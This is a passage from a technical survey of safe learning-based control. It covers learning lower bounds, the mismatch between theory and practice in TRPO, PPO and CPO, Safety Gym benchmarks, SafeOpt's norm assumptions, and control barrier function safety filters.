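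The bound applies to the worst plant in a small neighbourhood of the true one. Without that condition, an algorithm could ignore the data, always return the optimal controller for one particular plant, and have no excess cost on that plant.

In the paper's version of Doyle's example, the penalty on control effort and the variance of the sensor noise both equal σ. As σ falls, H grows like 2048σ^(−3/2), while the optimal cost and the information in each run approach constants. At σ = 0.01, the leading term of H is about 2 million. Better sensors make this problem harder to learn because the optimal controller reacts more aggressively to their measurements.

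An experiment's design also affects how hard it is to learn a good controller. In another example, Lee and colleagues varied the sensor so that the Hessian grew while the information in each run shrank. Strong test signals increased that information almost a thousandfold, although it still fell towards zero as the sensor changed further. In some cases, running a nearly optimal policy without test signals gives no information about a parameter that the optimum depends on. Adaptive controllers need varied inputs for much the same reason.

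The result is also encouraging, because a learner can still solve a fragile problem given a lot of data. For any given plant, H is a fixed number, so with informative experiments the excess cost keeps falling in proportion to 1/N. In the long run, no algorithm can do much better than estimating the plant and designing the controller as if the estimate were exact.

More data impro
ves performance on the plant that produced it, but does not widen the optimal controller's stability margin. At σ = 0.01, increasing the input strength by about 0.1% makes even the exact optimal controller unstable. If the plant drifts that far after training, the earlier data will not prevent instability.

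Data cannot correct a wrong assumption in the model either. Lee and colleagues give an example in which the engineer fixes one coefficient of the input at 1 + ε when its true value is 1, and the learner estimates only the other. Even with unlimited data, an excess cost proportional to ε²H remains. They suggest that designers of fragile systems consider H-infinity control or add fictitious noise, which sacrifices some performance.

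### A pole that the camera only partly sees

Experiments had already linked control limits to learning difficulty. In *How Are Learned Perception-Based Controllers Impacted by the Limits of Robust Control?*, Xu, Lee and colleagues (2021) trained controllers in simulation to balance a one-metre pole on a moving cart. They hid the top of the pole from the camera, so the controller received only the horizontal position of the highest visible point.

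Hiding more of the pole brings an unstable zero of the plant closer to the plant's unstable growth rate. This raises the minimum peak of |T|, the factor by which the loop amplifies sensor noise at the worst frequency. For each height, the table gives this minimum, calculated from Xu and colleagues' formula, and the share of 100 trials in which a reinforcement learning policy balanced the pole for ten seconds.

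| Height of highest visible point | Minimum peak of \|T\| | Success with exact positions | Success with depth camera | Success with colour camera |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 m | 1.0 | 100% | 100% | 58% |
| 0.9 m | 2.1 | 100% | 99% | 1% |
| 0.8 m | 2.9 | 100% | 69% | 0% |
| 0.7 m | 3.9 | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The typical error in the estimated position was 0.03% of its range with the depth camera and 0.25% with the colour camera. That small difference mattered much more when part of the pole was hidden, as the theory predicts. Training also took longer as the visible point moved down and the images got worse.

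Noise amplification alone cannot explain the last row, where the policy failed even with exact positions. Xu and colleagues suggest that only nearly optimal policies get a useful reward on the hardest tasks, which leaves the learner with little guidance, but they did not test this, and their evidence comes from one simulated machine. Lee and colleagues later offered their lower bound as a theoretical justification for such results.

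Xu and colleagues also designed H-infinity controllers from models fitted to the same kinds of observation. These controllers succeeded less often than the learned policies in most conditions. With exact positions, they balanced the pole in 76% of trials at 1.0 metre and 26% at 0.8 metres. They usually worked well when the pole began nearly upright, but failed almost at once when it started at a larger angle, where the linear model was less accurate. They needed only a few hundred data points to perform their best, while the learned policies trained for up to 10,000 attempts. Xu and colleagues suggest that combining several linear models could match the learned policies and still need much less data.

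*Accuracy Prevents Robustness in Perception-based Control* (Al Makdah, Katewa and Pasqualetti, 2019) proves that accuracy and robustness conflict when a controller estimates the state from camera images and learns the noise statistics from a finite training set. Algorithms that minimise the estimation error for the learned statistics tend to do badly when the real sensor behaves differently. Larger and more varied training sets make performance more robust but limit accuracy under normal conditions.

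## Deep reinforcement learning with improvement and constraint theorems

Fazel and colleagues proved convergence for an algorithm that an engineer could run on a linear plant. In *deep reinforcement learning*, where the policy is a neural network with thousands of parameters or more, the best-known theorems describe updates that are too slow or too difficult to compute. Researchers prove that an ideal update improves the policy, or keeps it close to a safety limit, and then implement an approximation of that update. Several studies have measured the size of this algorithm mismatch.

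### The improvement bound

A deep reinforcement learning policy usually assigns a probability to each action instead of choosing one. Its score, η, is the expected total reward, with a reward t steps ahead multiplied by γᵗ, where γ is the *discount factor*. With the common choice γ = 0.99, a reward of 1 at every step adds up to 1/(1 − γ) = 100.

One bad update can ruin a neural network policy, and the learner must choose each update using only data from the old policy. In *Trust Region Policy Optimization*, Schulman, Levine and colleagues (2015) estimated the new policy's score with a *surrogate objective*, L, which is the old policy's score plus the average *advantage* of the new policy's actions in the states the old policy visited. An action's advantage is how much more total reward the old policy would collect by taking that action now and then behaving as usual.

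The error in L comes from those states. A robot with a new gait reaches positions that the old gait never reached. L correctly counts the first moment at which the new policy departs from the old one, but not how later departures build on it. If the two policies disagree with probability α at each step, the error therefore grows with α². Schulman and colleagues proved that

η(new) ≥ L(new) − C·D, with C = 4εγ/(1 − γ)².

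Here ε is the size of the largest advantage of any action in any state. D is the largest *KL divergence* between the two policies in any state. KL divergence measures how much two probability distributions differ and is zero when they are identical.

If the new policy is the same as the old one, the right-hand side equals the old score. An algorithm that always picks the policy with the highest right-hand side therefore never lowers the score, a property called *monotonic improvement*. The proof assumes that the learner knows every advantage exactly.

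The difficulty is that C is large, about 39,600ε when γ = 0.99. A policy change with divergence D can raise the surrogate by at most about 141ε√D, while the penalty is 39,600εD. The gain can exceed the penalty only if D is below about 0.000013. Schulman and colleagues allowed an average divergence of 0.01 in their experiments, nearly 800 times that limit. They wrote that the theoretical penalty would lead to "prohibitively small steps".

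### What TRPO and PPO run instead

Schulman and colleagues' practical algorithm, *trust region policy optimisation* (TRPO), replaces most parts of the theorem's update.

| In the theorem | In TRPO |
|---|---|
| Penalty with coefficient C | Fixed limit on divergence, such as 0.01 |
| Largest divergence in any state | Average divergence over sampled states |
| Exact advantages | Estimates from sampled runs |
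| Exact maximisation | Approximate step, then a search for a step length that meets the limit |

They listed the first three changes openly. They could compute the largest divergence only when the task was balancing a pole on a cart, where the stricter limit slowed learning somewhat. Later implementations usually estimate advantages with a *value network*, a second neural network that predicts future reward.

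*Constrained Policy Optimization* (Achiam, Held and colleagues, 2017) proved a version of the theorem for the average divergence. This brings the theory closer to TRPO, but the new version only limits how much an update can lower the score, whereas the original theorem ruled out any loss.

*Proximal policy optimisation* (PPO) follows the theorem less closely than TRPO does. *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (2017) aimed to imitate TRPO's monotonic improvement with simpler calculations. PPO calculates the ratio of each sampled action's new probability to its old one. Once the ratio for a good action passes a limit such as 1.2, *clipping* removes any further reward for raising it. But clipping doesn't pull the ratio back, and a large step can push it far past the limit. *Beyond the Boundaries of Proximal Policy Optimization* (2024) notes that clipping therefore defines no formal trust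 region.

*Mirror Learning* (2022) later offered a different theoretical justification for PPO by placing its clipped objective in a broad family of updates with improvement guarantees. But those guarantees still apply to an ideal update, not one computed from a few thousand samples.

### Do the algorithms follow the theory?

Ilyas, Engstrom and colleagues (2018), in *A Closer Look at Deep Policy Gradients*, checked several steps of the argument on simulated walking robots. They estimated the true gradient from ten million steps of experience and compared it with estimates from about 2,000 steps, the usual amount. The correlation was poor, and sometimes zero or negative. It was worse later in training and on harder tasks, yet the policies kept improving.

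The value network had a similar problem. It fitted its training targets well, but on one robot its predictions differed from the rewards that followed by about 50%. It was still useful, because policies trained without a value baseline earned little more than a tenth of the reward.

Ilyas and colleagues also tested whether steps that raised the surrogate objective raised the true reward. They generally did early in training, but later they often lowered it. Using far more samples largely fixed this for TRPO but not for PPO, so sampling error cannot fully explain the problem in PPO.

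Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020), in *Implementation Matters in Deep Policy Gradients*, asked why PPO usually outperformed TRPO. They found nine additions in the standard PPO code that the PPO paper barely mentioned or left out, such as rescaling rewards, normalising observations and gradually lowering the learning rate. They trained both algorithms with and without such additions. The table gives the average reward on three simulated robots.

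| Algorithm | Walker | Hopper | Humanoid |
|---|---|---|---|
| TRPO | 2,791 | 2,043 | 586 |
| TRPO with additions | 3,050 | 2,466 | 1,030 |
| PPO without additions | 2,735 | 2,142 | 674 |
| PPO with additions | 3,292 | 2,513 | 806 |
| PPO with additions but no clipping | 2,867 | 2,371 | 831 |

On each robot, the additions made a bigger difference than the choice of algorithm. With them, TRPO beat PPO on the humanoid. Clipping, which many researchers had credited for PPO's success, mattered less than expected. But the version without clipping scored 13% lower than full PPO on the walker, a gap larger than the statistical uncertainty, so *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) goes too far in calling the two indistinguishable.

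Engstrom and colleagues also measured how far each update moved the policy. The average divergence stayed within bounds for both algorithms, but the largest probability ratios repeatedly exceeded PPO's limit. The original theorem requires the divergence to be limited in every state, and a small average does not ensure that. PPO's good results are therefore evidence that a particular program works with all its additions, but they are little evidence that each update improves the policy.

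### Adding a limit on cost

Improvement theorems concern reward, and a policy can earn more reward by taking more risks. To separate reward from risk, researchers use a *constrained Markov decision process*. An ordinary Markov decision process consists of states, actions, a reward, and probabilities for the next state that depend only on the current state and action. The constrained version adds a cost, for example 1 for each step in a dangerous area, and a limit d. The aim is to maximise expected reward among policies whose expected total cost is at most d.

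*Lagrangian methods* are a simple way to attempt this. They subtract λ times the cost from the reward, raising λ while the cost is above the limit and lowering it while the cost is below. Achiam and colleagues point out that any guarantee for such a method applies only to the policy it converges to, so policies during training may exceed the limit.

Their own method, *constrained policy optimisation* (CPO), aims to respect the limit throughout training. Each update maximises the surrogate for reward while keeping a similar surrogate for cost below d and the average divergence below δ. If the learner solves this problem exactly, the new policy's expected cost is at most

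d + √(2δ)·γ·ε_c/(1 − γ)².

Here ε_c is the largest amount, in any state, by which expected future cost changes when the new policy, rather than the old one, chooses the next action. With δ = 0.01 and γ = 0.99, the permitted excess is about 1,400ε_c. If an unsafe step has a cost of 1, the discounted total cost of any policy is at most 100. Once ε_c reaches about 0.07, the theorem's bound is above this maximum.

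CPO also solves the problem only approximately. It uses sampled estimates and simplified versions of the objective and constraints, so it can produce a policy that breaks the limit. If no nearby policy appears to satisfy the limit, CPO takes a *recovery step* that reduces cost and ignores reward. *First Order Constrained Optimization in Policy Space* (2020) warns that such recovery is often difficult.

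In the 2017 experiments, CPO kept costs close to the limit for a simulated point robot, a four-legged robot and a humanoid. A Lagrangian method usually met the limit eventually but exceeded it during training. For most of these learners, Achiam and colleagues also added a safety margin that was not part of the theorem, in the form of an extra cost based on a learned prediction of danger.

### Safety Gym

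OpenAI's *Safety Gym* (2019) gave researchers a common set of harder tests. *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, by Ray, Achiam and Amodei, used them to compare CPO with Lagrangian methods. Achiam was also the CPO paper's first author, so he was helping to test his own method. Three kinds of robot had to reach goals, press buttons or push boxes in 18 environments with hazards such as fragile vases and moving objects. The limit was an average of 25 unsafe steps per 1,000-step episode.

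The table gives results relative to PPO without any constraint. "Excess cost" is the amount above the limit at the end of training.

| Method | Reward | Excess cost | Cost over all of training |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO, no constraint | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| CPO | 0.78 | 0.59 | 0.65 |
| TRPO-Lagrangian | 0.33 | 0.02 | 0.27 |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 0.24 | 0.03 | 0.25 |

CPO, the method with a theorem about every update, broke the limit in almost every environment, while the simpler methods came close to meeting it. Ray and colleagues acknowledged that this contradicted the 2017 result and blamed CPO's approximation errors. They left out the learned prediction of danger, tuned each method by hand and ran only three random seeds per environment, so the comparison does not show each method at its best.

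The Lagrangian methods also achieved some of their safety by doing very little. On the four-legged robot, PPO-Lagrangian earned essentially no reward. CPO earned about half as much reward there as unconstrained PPO, but its excess cost was slightly higher than PPO's.

### What a limit on expected cost permits

An average limit of 25 unsafe steps per episode permits 39 episodes with no unsafe steps and one in which all 1,000 steps are unsafe. If a single unsafe step can kill someone, the limit doesn't match the safety requirement.

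Wagner, Kanwar and Ong (2025), in *SB-TRPO*, make this objection and set the cost limit to zero. Costs are never negative, so an expected cost of zero means violations have probability zero. When they raised the limit to 15 for existing methods, those methods became much less safe on the easier tasks without earning much more reward.

Safety during training needs its own proof. In Safety Gym, the simpler robots trained for 10 million steps, so a learner that met the limit exactly throughout would still take 250,000 unsafe steps. Ray and colleagues add that standard learners that don't store past experience must keep having unsafe experiences to learn from them. Wagner and colleagues set the problem aside by assuming that training happens in simulation or another controlled setting.

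### Results from 2025 and 2026

Wagner and colleagues compared their method with ten others on seven tasks from *Safety Gymnasium*, the successor to Safety Gym, with the limit set to zero. They counted an episode as safe only if it contained no violation, and gave reward only for safe episodes.

| Method | Safe episodes, lowest to highest task | Tasks with positive reward |
|---|---|---|
| CPO | 77% to 100% | 2 of 7 |
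| PPO-Lagrangian | 45% to 86% | 5 of 7 |
| SB-TRPO | 66% to 100% | 7 of 7 |

Here CPO was safer than PPO-Lagrangian, the reverse of the 2019 result. The cost limit of zero probably explains much of this. CPO can rarely find a nearby policy with zero cost, so it spends much of its training on recovery steps. Wagner and colleagues measured the direction of CPO's updates on one task and found that most pointed in directions that would either leave reward unchanged or reduce it.

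Their own method also has a theorem, under which its ideal update drives the cost to zero on a problem with finitely many states and actions, whenever a zero-cost policy exists. But the version they ran still had violations in about a third of episodes on the hardest task. They attribute the remaining violations across all the methods partly to rare cost signals and noisy gradients, and recommend adding run-time safeguards, such as filters that override the policy.

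Lagrangian methods again do well with a looser limit. In *CRAX*, Tomilin, Boustani and colleagues (2026) trained eight algorithms on eight simulated tasks at three levels of difficulty, with an average cost limit of 25.

| Method | Met the limit, all levels | Met the limit, hardest level | Highest reward within the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO-Lagrangian | 96% | 100% | 2 of 24 |
| FOCOPS | 83% | 88% | 6 of 24 |
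| P3O | 71% | 75% | 8 of 24 |
| CRPO | 58% | 38% | 3 of 24 |
| PPO, no constraint | 12% | 0% | 2 of 24 |

On this benchmark, having a theorem was a poor guide to which method would stay within the limit. CRPO, which alternates between raising reward and reducing constraint violations, has a proof of convergence, but it met the limit much less often than PPO-Lagrangian. Another method, which its inventors called "almost surely safe", met the limit in only 25% of cases. FOCOPS did better while approximating nearly the same ideal update as CPO with less computation.

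*SteinGate* (2026) tested CPO itself on four Safety Gymnasium tasks. CPO earned fairly high rewards, but its costs stayed near or above the limit, and it often violated the limit during training.

*Cone-Constrained Safe Policy Learning With Finite-Step Improvement Guarantees* (2026) reports the best recent figures. In simulation, its method broke the constraint in fewer than 0.5% of episodes on two navigation tasks, with rewards close to those of the best competing method. This rate was measured over five random seeds per task.

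### Theory as a source of algorithms

The defence of these theorems is that they led to useful algorithms. Schulman and colleagues compared TRPO with an older method that differed mainly in using a fixed penalty on policy change instead of a fixed limit. Both learned the easier tasks, but only TRPO learned to hop and walk. The theorem's guarantee did not cover steps as large as TRPO's, but it did identify a quantity worth limiting. *Mirror Learning* likewise credits PPO with stabilising training on a wide variety of tasks, even though PPO violates the principle it is based on.

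Success on benchmarks is weaker support for the theory than it may seem, because similar results were often possible without any improvement theorem. Engstrom and colleagues cite two earlier studies in which fairly simple random search matched PPO and TRPO on many of the same tasks.

Researchers still build on these bounds. *Cantelli Constrained Policy Optimization* (2026) starts from CPO's limit on each update. *Group Adaptive Clipping Policy Optimization* (2026) applies TRPO's bound to reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which the learner earns reward for answers that can be checked. It states the bound in terms of the largest divergence but then limits the average divergence over a sample, as TRPO did eleven years earlier.

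## Safe exploration with Gaussian processes

The learners in Safety Gym found out which actions were unsafe by taking them. An engineer tuning a real drone or a doctor adjusting a brain stimulator cannot accept that. For such cases, Yanan Sui and colleagues published *SafeOpt* in 2015. The algorithm tries one setting of a machine after another, and they proved that, with a probability the user chooses, it never tries an unsafe one.

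SafeOpt is a form of *Bayesian optimisation*, which fits a statistical model to all the trials so far and uses it to choose the next one. It typically tunes two or three numbers in an existing controller and can make progress within tens of trials.

### How SafeOpt chooses a trial

Let s be the setting, for example one gain in a controller, and let f(s) be a score that the engineer measures by running the machine. A setting is safe if its score is at least some threshold h. The engineer does not know f but must know at least one safe setting to start from. SafeOpt then repeats four steps:

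1. It fits a *Gaussian process* to the measurements. For every setting, this model gives an estimate μ(s) and a standard deviation σ(s), which is small near settings already tried and grows further away. The user supplies a *kernel*, κ(s, s′), which fixes how closely the scores of two settings should be related.
2. It calculates a lower bound, μ − βσ, and an upper bound, μ + βσ. The number β sets the width of this band.
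3. It forms a *safe set* of all settings whose lower bound is at least h.
4. Within the safe set, it looks for settings that could be the best and settings that could enlarge the set, and tries the most uncertain of these.

The original algorithm also uses a known limit on how steeply f can change. A variant popular in robotics and the following example both omit this limit.

Let the threshold be 0.5 and the kernel κ(s, s′) = exp(−(s − s′)²/2), which is a bump of height 1. The true score is a bump of the same width but height 2, centred at s = 0.76, so settings between −0.91 and 2.42 are safe. The engineer knows only that s = 0 is safe, and measures a score of 1.5 there, without noise. The model then gives

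μ(s) = 1.5κ(s, 0) and σ(s) = √(1 − κ(s, 0)²).

With β = 2, the lower bound stays above 0.5 up to a distance of 0.45 from the start. SafeOpt tries s = 0.45, at the edge of the safe set, measures 1.91, and recalculates.

| Setting s | True score | Lower bound after one trial | Lower bound after two trials |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1.71 | 1.07 | 1.65 |
| 0.8 | 2.00 | −0.29 | 1.59 |
| 1.2 | 1.81 | −1.02 | 0.74 |
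| 1.6 | 1.40 | −1.50 | −0.26 |

The safe set now reaches s = 1.29 and includes the best setting.

### The norm inside beta

These lower bounds are correct because β = 2 is large enough for this particular function. In general, the proof needs a value such as

β = B + R√(2(γ + 1 + ln(1/δ))).

Here R is the size of the measurement noise, δ is the accepted probability that any trial is unsafe, and γ is the most information the trials so far could have given about f. Without noise, β equals B, an upper bound on the *RKHS norm* of f.

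A reproducing kernel Hilbert space (RKHS) consists of all sums of scaled copies of the kernel, and the limits of such sums. If f is a sum of bumps with heights aᵢ at positions sᵢ, its squared norm is the sum of aᵢaⱼκ(sᵢ, sⱼ) over all pairs i and j. The true score in the example is one bump of height 2, so its norm is 2.

The norm measures how large and how wiggly a function is, relative to the chosen kernel. In the example, a function that falls from 1.5 to 0.4 over a distance of 0.45 must have a norm of at least 2.7. If it falls as far over a distance of 0.1, its norm must be at least 11. If the kernel were more than about 1.4 times as wide, the example's true score would have no finite norm, so no value of B would satisfy the theorem.

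The theorem assumes that f belongs to the kernel's space, that its norm is at most a known B, that the noise has a known size, and that the starting setting is safe. The original version also assumes a known limit on how steeply f can change. Under these assumptions, the probability that SafeOpt ever tries an unsafe setting is at most δ. This probability is over the noise, because f is a fixed property of the machine. SafeOpt also approaches the best setting it can safely reach from the starting setting, which may not be the best overall if unsafe settings lie between the two.

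An engineer can measure noise and often has one working setting, but the norm is much harder to obtain. Wenzel, Tokmak and Fiedler (2026), in *Reliable sampling-based RKHS norm estimation via superconvergence*, explain that finite data generally give only an underestimate, because the true function may wiggle between the measured points. In the example, the first measurement shows that the norm is at least 1.5, and the second raises this lower bound to 1.98. Further measurements can raise it again, but they never give an upper bound. Fiedler, Menn and colleagues (2024), in *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization*, reviewed the known mathematical expressions for the norm and found none that turns realistic engineering knowledge into a numerical upper bound.

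Feedback makes the difficulty worse because a tiny change of setting near the edge of stability can change the score enormously, as Tokmak, Krishnan and colleagues (2025) point out in *Safe exploration in reproducing kernel Hilbert spaces*. The chemical vessel's total cost rises to infinity as its gain k falls to 0.2, the edge of stability, so a score based on that cost has no finite norm over a range that includes 0.2. Stopping each trial after a fixed number of steps makes the score finite, but it can still be very steep.

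### When beta is wrong

Suppose the machine's score did fall to 0.4 at s = 0.45, so that its norm was 2.7 or more. The first measurement could still be 1.5. With B = 2, SafeOpt would then make the same choice as before, and its first new trial would be unsafe.

If the engineer guesses B = 10 to be cautious, the safe set extends only 0.10 from the starting setting. SafeOpt searches a grid of settings, so with a spacing of 0.2 it would find no new safe setting and stop.

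Most implementations avoid the norm by fixing β at 2, 3 or 4. Under the Gaussian model, a band of two standard deviations contains the true score at any one setting about 95% of the time. But the safety proof needs the band to contain the whole function throughout the search, and a real machine's score need not resemble a random draw from the model. The proof therefore does not apply when β is fixed this way, which is another case of algorithm mismatch. Fiedler and colleagues knew of no earlier implementation that used a theoretically valid β. *A Decade of Bayesian Optimization for Controller Tuning and Robot Learning* (Stenger, Brunzema and colleagues, 2026) reports that a constant is still the usual choice.

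Fiedler and colleagues first tested the band by itself. They generated 100 random functions with a norm of 10 and drew 10,000 noisy data sets from each. With β = 2, the band failed to contain the whole function for 27% of data sets on average, and this rate varied widely between functions.

They then ran SafeOpt 10,000 times on each of 100 such functions, with 20 trials per run and δ = 0.01. The last column of the table shows LoSBO, their proposed replacement for SafeOpt. "Performance" is how far the final setting's score rose from the safety threshold towards the maximum.

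| | β = 2 | B = 2.5 | B = 10 (correct) | B = 20 | LoSBO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Runs that never began exploring | 1.9% | 3.2% | 30.4% | 68.3% | 0.02% |
| Runs with an unsafe trial | 3.95% | 0.86% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| The same, for the worst function | 28.6% | 13.4% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Performance | 88.8% | 88.8% | 82.5% | 76.7% | 90.9% |

With B = 2.5, a quarter of the correct value, the average violation rate was below 1%. A low average is not enough, because the theorem limits the risk for each function separately and an engineer's one machine might be the worst case. The correct bound prevented every violation but also kept nearly a third of runs from exploring at all. Doubling the bound raised that share to more than two thirds.

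SafeOpt also ran unsafe trials when its kernel was four times too wide, so knowing the norm under the right kernel would not be enough. The tests used synthetic functions with thresholds set close to their average values, so the percentages do not predict how often a real robot would fail, but they do show that the premise matters in practice as well as in the proof.

Tuning β on the machine first would not solve the problem, because the tuning trials could be unsafe. In *Safety in safe Bayesian optimization and its ramifications for control*, Fiedler, Menn and Trimpe (2025) restate the 2024 results for control engineers and conclude that nobody can currently ensure that a SafeOpt-type algorithm is safe in practice if its safety depends on a norm bound.

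### A limit on steepness instead

Fiedler and colleagues designed *LoSBO* (Lipschitz-only safe Bayesian optimisation) to remove the norm from the safety argument. It requires a *Lipschitz constant* L, which is a limit on how fast the score can change, and a limit E on the noise. After measuring a score y at one setting, LoSBO accepts any other setting at distance d for which

y − E − Ld ≥ h.

The guarantee holds because the true score at the measured setting is at least y − E, and over a distance d it can fall by at most Ld. In the example, if L = 1.25 and E = 0.1, a measurement of 1.5 shows that every setting within a distance of 0.72 is safe. This guarantee involves no probability, and β no longer affects safety, so the engineer can adjust it freely to improve the search. But LoSBO lacks SafeOpt's proof that the search will approach the best reachable setting.

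Engineers understand a limit on steepness better than a norm, and the 2025 paper suggests deriving the limit from physics or a detailed simulation, but it still has to be correct. In the experiments above, Fiedler and colleagues calculated L from the true function and added 10%, which an engineer cannot do when the function is unknown. LoSBO's zero violations therefore follow from its theorem and do not test whether engineers can find a valid L. Tokmak and colleagues object that estimating L is about as hard as estimating the norm. Both can be huge near the edge of stability, and the vessel's total cost has no finite Lipschitz constant either.

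### Estimating the norm from data

*PACSBO* (Tokmak, Schön and Baumann, 2024) keeps SafeOpt's structure but estimates B during the search. It generates many random functions that fit the measurements, calculates their norms, and sets B at least as high as the average norm plus a statistical margin. In a test on a function with a norm of 1, the minimum B was 5.71 after 5 measurements, 2.96 after 20 and 1.71 after 50, so the method becomes less conservative as data accumulate.

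The new premise is that the random functions have, on average, at least as large a norm as the real function. Tokmak and colleagues acknowledge that one can construct functions that violate it, especially when the true norm is very large and there are few measurements. Their theorem covers only the estimate of the norm, and they left a proof of safety to later work.

The 2025 paper by Tokmak, Krishnan and colleagues gives that proof under a different assumption, that the norms of the real function and of the random ones are independent draws from the same probability distribution. If so, the real norm is unlikely to exceed nearly all the others. With the paper's usual settings, the method generates 1,000 random functions, can discard just under 80 of the largest norms, and takes the next largest as B. The theorem then guarantees, with 99% confidence, that all trials are safe with probability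 at least 0.9 × 0.99, or about 89%.

In a test on 200 artificial functions, the method underestimated the norm only twice. But these functions were random sums of kernels, similar to those the method generates, so the test favoured the premise. Tokmak and colleagues concede that the premise amounts to a prior belief about which functions occur in nature. A real machine has one fixed function, and nobody can sample from the distribution that function supposedly came from.

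Wenzel and colleagues have since developed an estimator with a firmer mathematical basis. It extrapolates from how the norm of the fitted function grows as the measurement grid becomes finer. However, it needs noise-free measurements at points spread over the whole range, all of which must already be safe to visit. The method suits an engineer approximating a controller that a computer can already calculate, but not one searching for safe settings on a machine.

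They write that no general solution exists yet, and new methods often still assume a known norm. *Safe Bayesian optimization across noise models via scenario programming* (2025) does so, as does *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026), which extends the assumption to the machine's unknown dynamics and argues that no policy can be certified as safe without some prior knowledge.

### Allowing a chosen number of violations

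If the user accepts some unsafe trials, a guarantee is possible without any assumption about the shape of f. *Bayesian Optimization with Formal Safety Guarantees via Online Conformal Prediction* (Zhang, Park and Simeone, 2023) presents an algorithm that lets the user choose a violation rate, such as 10%. The algorithm compares a running count of unsafe trials with the number allowed. Each unsafe trial raises β, which widens the band, and safe trials gradually lower β again. If the count gets too far ahead of the number allowed, β becomes infinite and the algorithm returns to the settings the user knew were safe at the start.

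This last step makes the proof hold for any function, because the algorithm can always stop adding violations. The user still needs a safe starting point and must learn after each trial whether it was safe. If the safety measurements are noisy, the method needs a bound on how often large noise occurs, and the guarantee holds only with a chosen probability.

Zhang and colleagues compared their method with SafeOpt on a synthetic problem, using a kernel three times too wide. Over 50 trials with an allowed violation rate of 30%, their method stayed within the limit throughout. SafeOpt, which aims for no violations, exceeded 30% for a considerable part of the search. With the correct kernel and a valid norm bound, SafeOpt had no violations, as its theorem guarantees.

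Like Safety Gym's limit on average cost, this guarantee is useful only where people can tolerate individual violations. In one of the paper's applications, an unsafe trial means recommending a film the user rates below 4 out of 5, and a few such recommendations do little harm. The proof also assumes that the machine survives each violation and can return to its starting setting.

### Trials on real machines

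SafeOpt-type methods have worked well on hardware despite these problems. Stenger and colleagues list applications to quadrotors, rotary drives, legged robots and a Furuta pendulum, in which a motor-driven arm balances a rod upright. PACSBO tuned two controller gains on such a pendulum without a failure in the 15 samples reported, and the 2025 method did the same over 30 iterations. Menn and colleagues applied the Lipschitz approach to a car's steering controller.

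These trials show that the methods can improve real controllers with few experiments, and that a fixed β can produce usefully cautious behaviour. They do not confirm SafeOpt's theorem where the engineers used a β it does not justify. The results support only a particular choice of kernel, β and starting point on a particular machine, and 30 trials without a failure could not rule out a failure rate of several percent. One team, cited by Stenger and colleagues, reported safety violations after choosing the model's parameters badly.

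Fiedler and colleagues accept that a fixed β can work well, but they regard using one as cautious optimisation, which is a different task from avoiding every unsafe trial. Caution may be enough for a laboratory pendulum that can fall over without damage. When failure does so little harm, they recommend methods that learn from occasional crashes, since these can explore more aggressively and may find better controllers.

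## Safety filters around learned policies

A *safety filter* intervenes while the machine runs, whereas SafeOpt only decides which settings are safe to try. The filter sits between the policy and the plant, checks each command against a model, and changes only those that would lead to danger. The policy can be an unverified neural network because the safety proof concerns only the filter. The constraint theorems used in training guarantee only that constraints hold on average, but a filter's theorem can rule out every violation during and after learning, as long as its premises hold.

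### The barrier condition

Many filters use a *control barrier function*, h. It is positive inside the safe set, zero on the edge and negative outside. In Ames, Xu and colleagues (2016), in *Control Barrier Function Based Quadratic Programs for Safety Critical Systems*, the central condition is, in its simplest form,

dh/dt ≥ −αh,

where α is a positive number. The condition allows h to shrink, but only at a rate proportional to h itself, so the machine must slow down as it nears the edge. If h starts positive, it stays at or above h(0)e^(−αt), which never reaches zero. The safe set is therefore invariant.

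Earlier work often required dh/dt ≥ 0 everywhere in the set, which stops a machine from moving closer to the edge. Applying that rule only at the edge avoids this, but it can produce abrupt commands that switch rapidly back and forth.

The filter is a small optimisation. At each moment it finds the command u that minimises

|u − u_policy|²

among all commands that satisfy the barrier condition. A policy command that already satisfies the condition passes through unchanged. If the model is linear in the command, this is a quadratic program, which an onboard computer can solve many times a second.

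### A robot and a wall

Let x be a robot's distance from a wall in metres. The model is dx/dt = u, so the robot moves at exactly the commanded velocity u. With h = x, the filter requires u ≥ −αx. Suppose α is 0.5 per second and the policy always drives towards the wall at 1 metre per second. The filter does nothing until the robot is 2 metres away. It then limits the speed in proportion to the distance, for example to 0.5 metres per second at 1 metre, so the robot approaches the wall without ever reaching it.

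If the floor slopes, the plant becomes dx/dt = u + d, where the drift d can be as large as δ = 0.2 metres per second in either direction. When the drift is δ towards the wall, the filter allows dx/dt = −αx − δ, which is zero only at x = −δ/α = −0.4 metres. The robot can therefore hit the wall at 0.2 metres per second. If the wall were only a painted line, the robot could settle 0.4 metres beyond it.

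Requiring u ≥ −αx + δ restores safety, because dx/dt ≥ −αx then holds even under the worst drift. The range of drifts is an uncertainty set, as in robust control, and covering the whole set again makes the design conservative. The robot now stops 40 centimetres short of the wall with no drift, and 80 centimetres short with the strongest drift away from the wall.

A larger α reduces these distances. At α = 5, the original filter lets the robot settle only 4 centimetres beyond the line, but it allows full speed until the robot is 20 centimetres from the wall. If the filter checks commands only every 0.3 seconds, the robot can travel 30 centimetres between checks and hit the wall even without drift.

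### Input-to-state safety

*Input-to-State Safety With Control Barrier Functions* (Kolathaya and Ames, 2018) studies this effect in general. A set is *input-to-state safe* if, under a bounded disturbance, the system stays within a larger set that shrinks to the original as the disturbance goes to zero. For the original wall filter, the larger set extends δ/α beyond the wall, so a small disturbance weakens the guarantee only a little.

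Not every safe controller has this property. Kolathaya and Ames give the example dx/dt = −x + x²u, where safety means keeping x at or below 2. Without disturbances, u = 0 is safe because x decays. But if a constant disturbance of 1 is added to u, x grows from 2 to infinity in about 0.7 units of time. With the controller u = −x² instead, their theorem guarantees that x never exceeds 2.25 under the same disturbance.

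The general repair uses the number b, which measures how strongly the command affects h. The filter requires

dh/dt ≥ −αh + b²/ε

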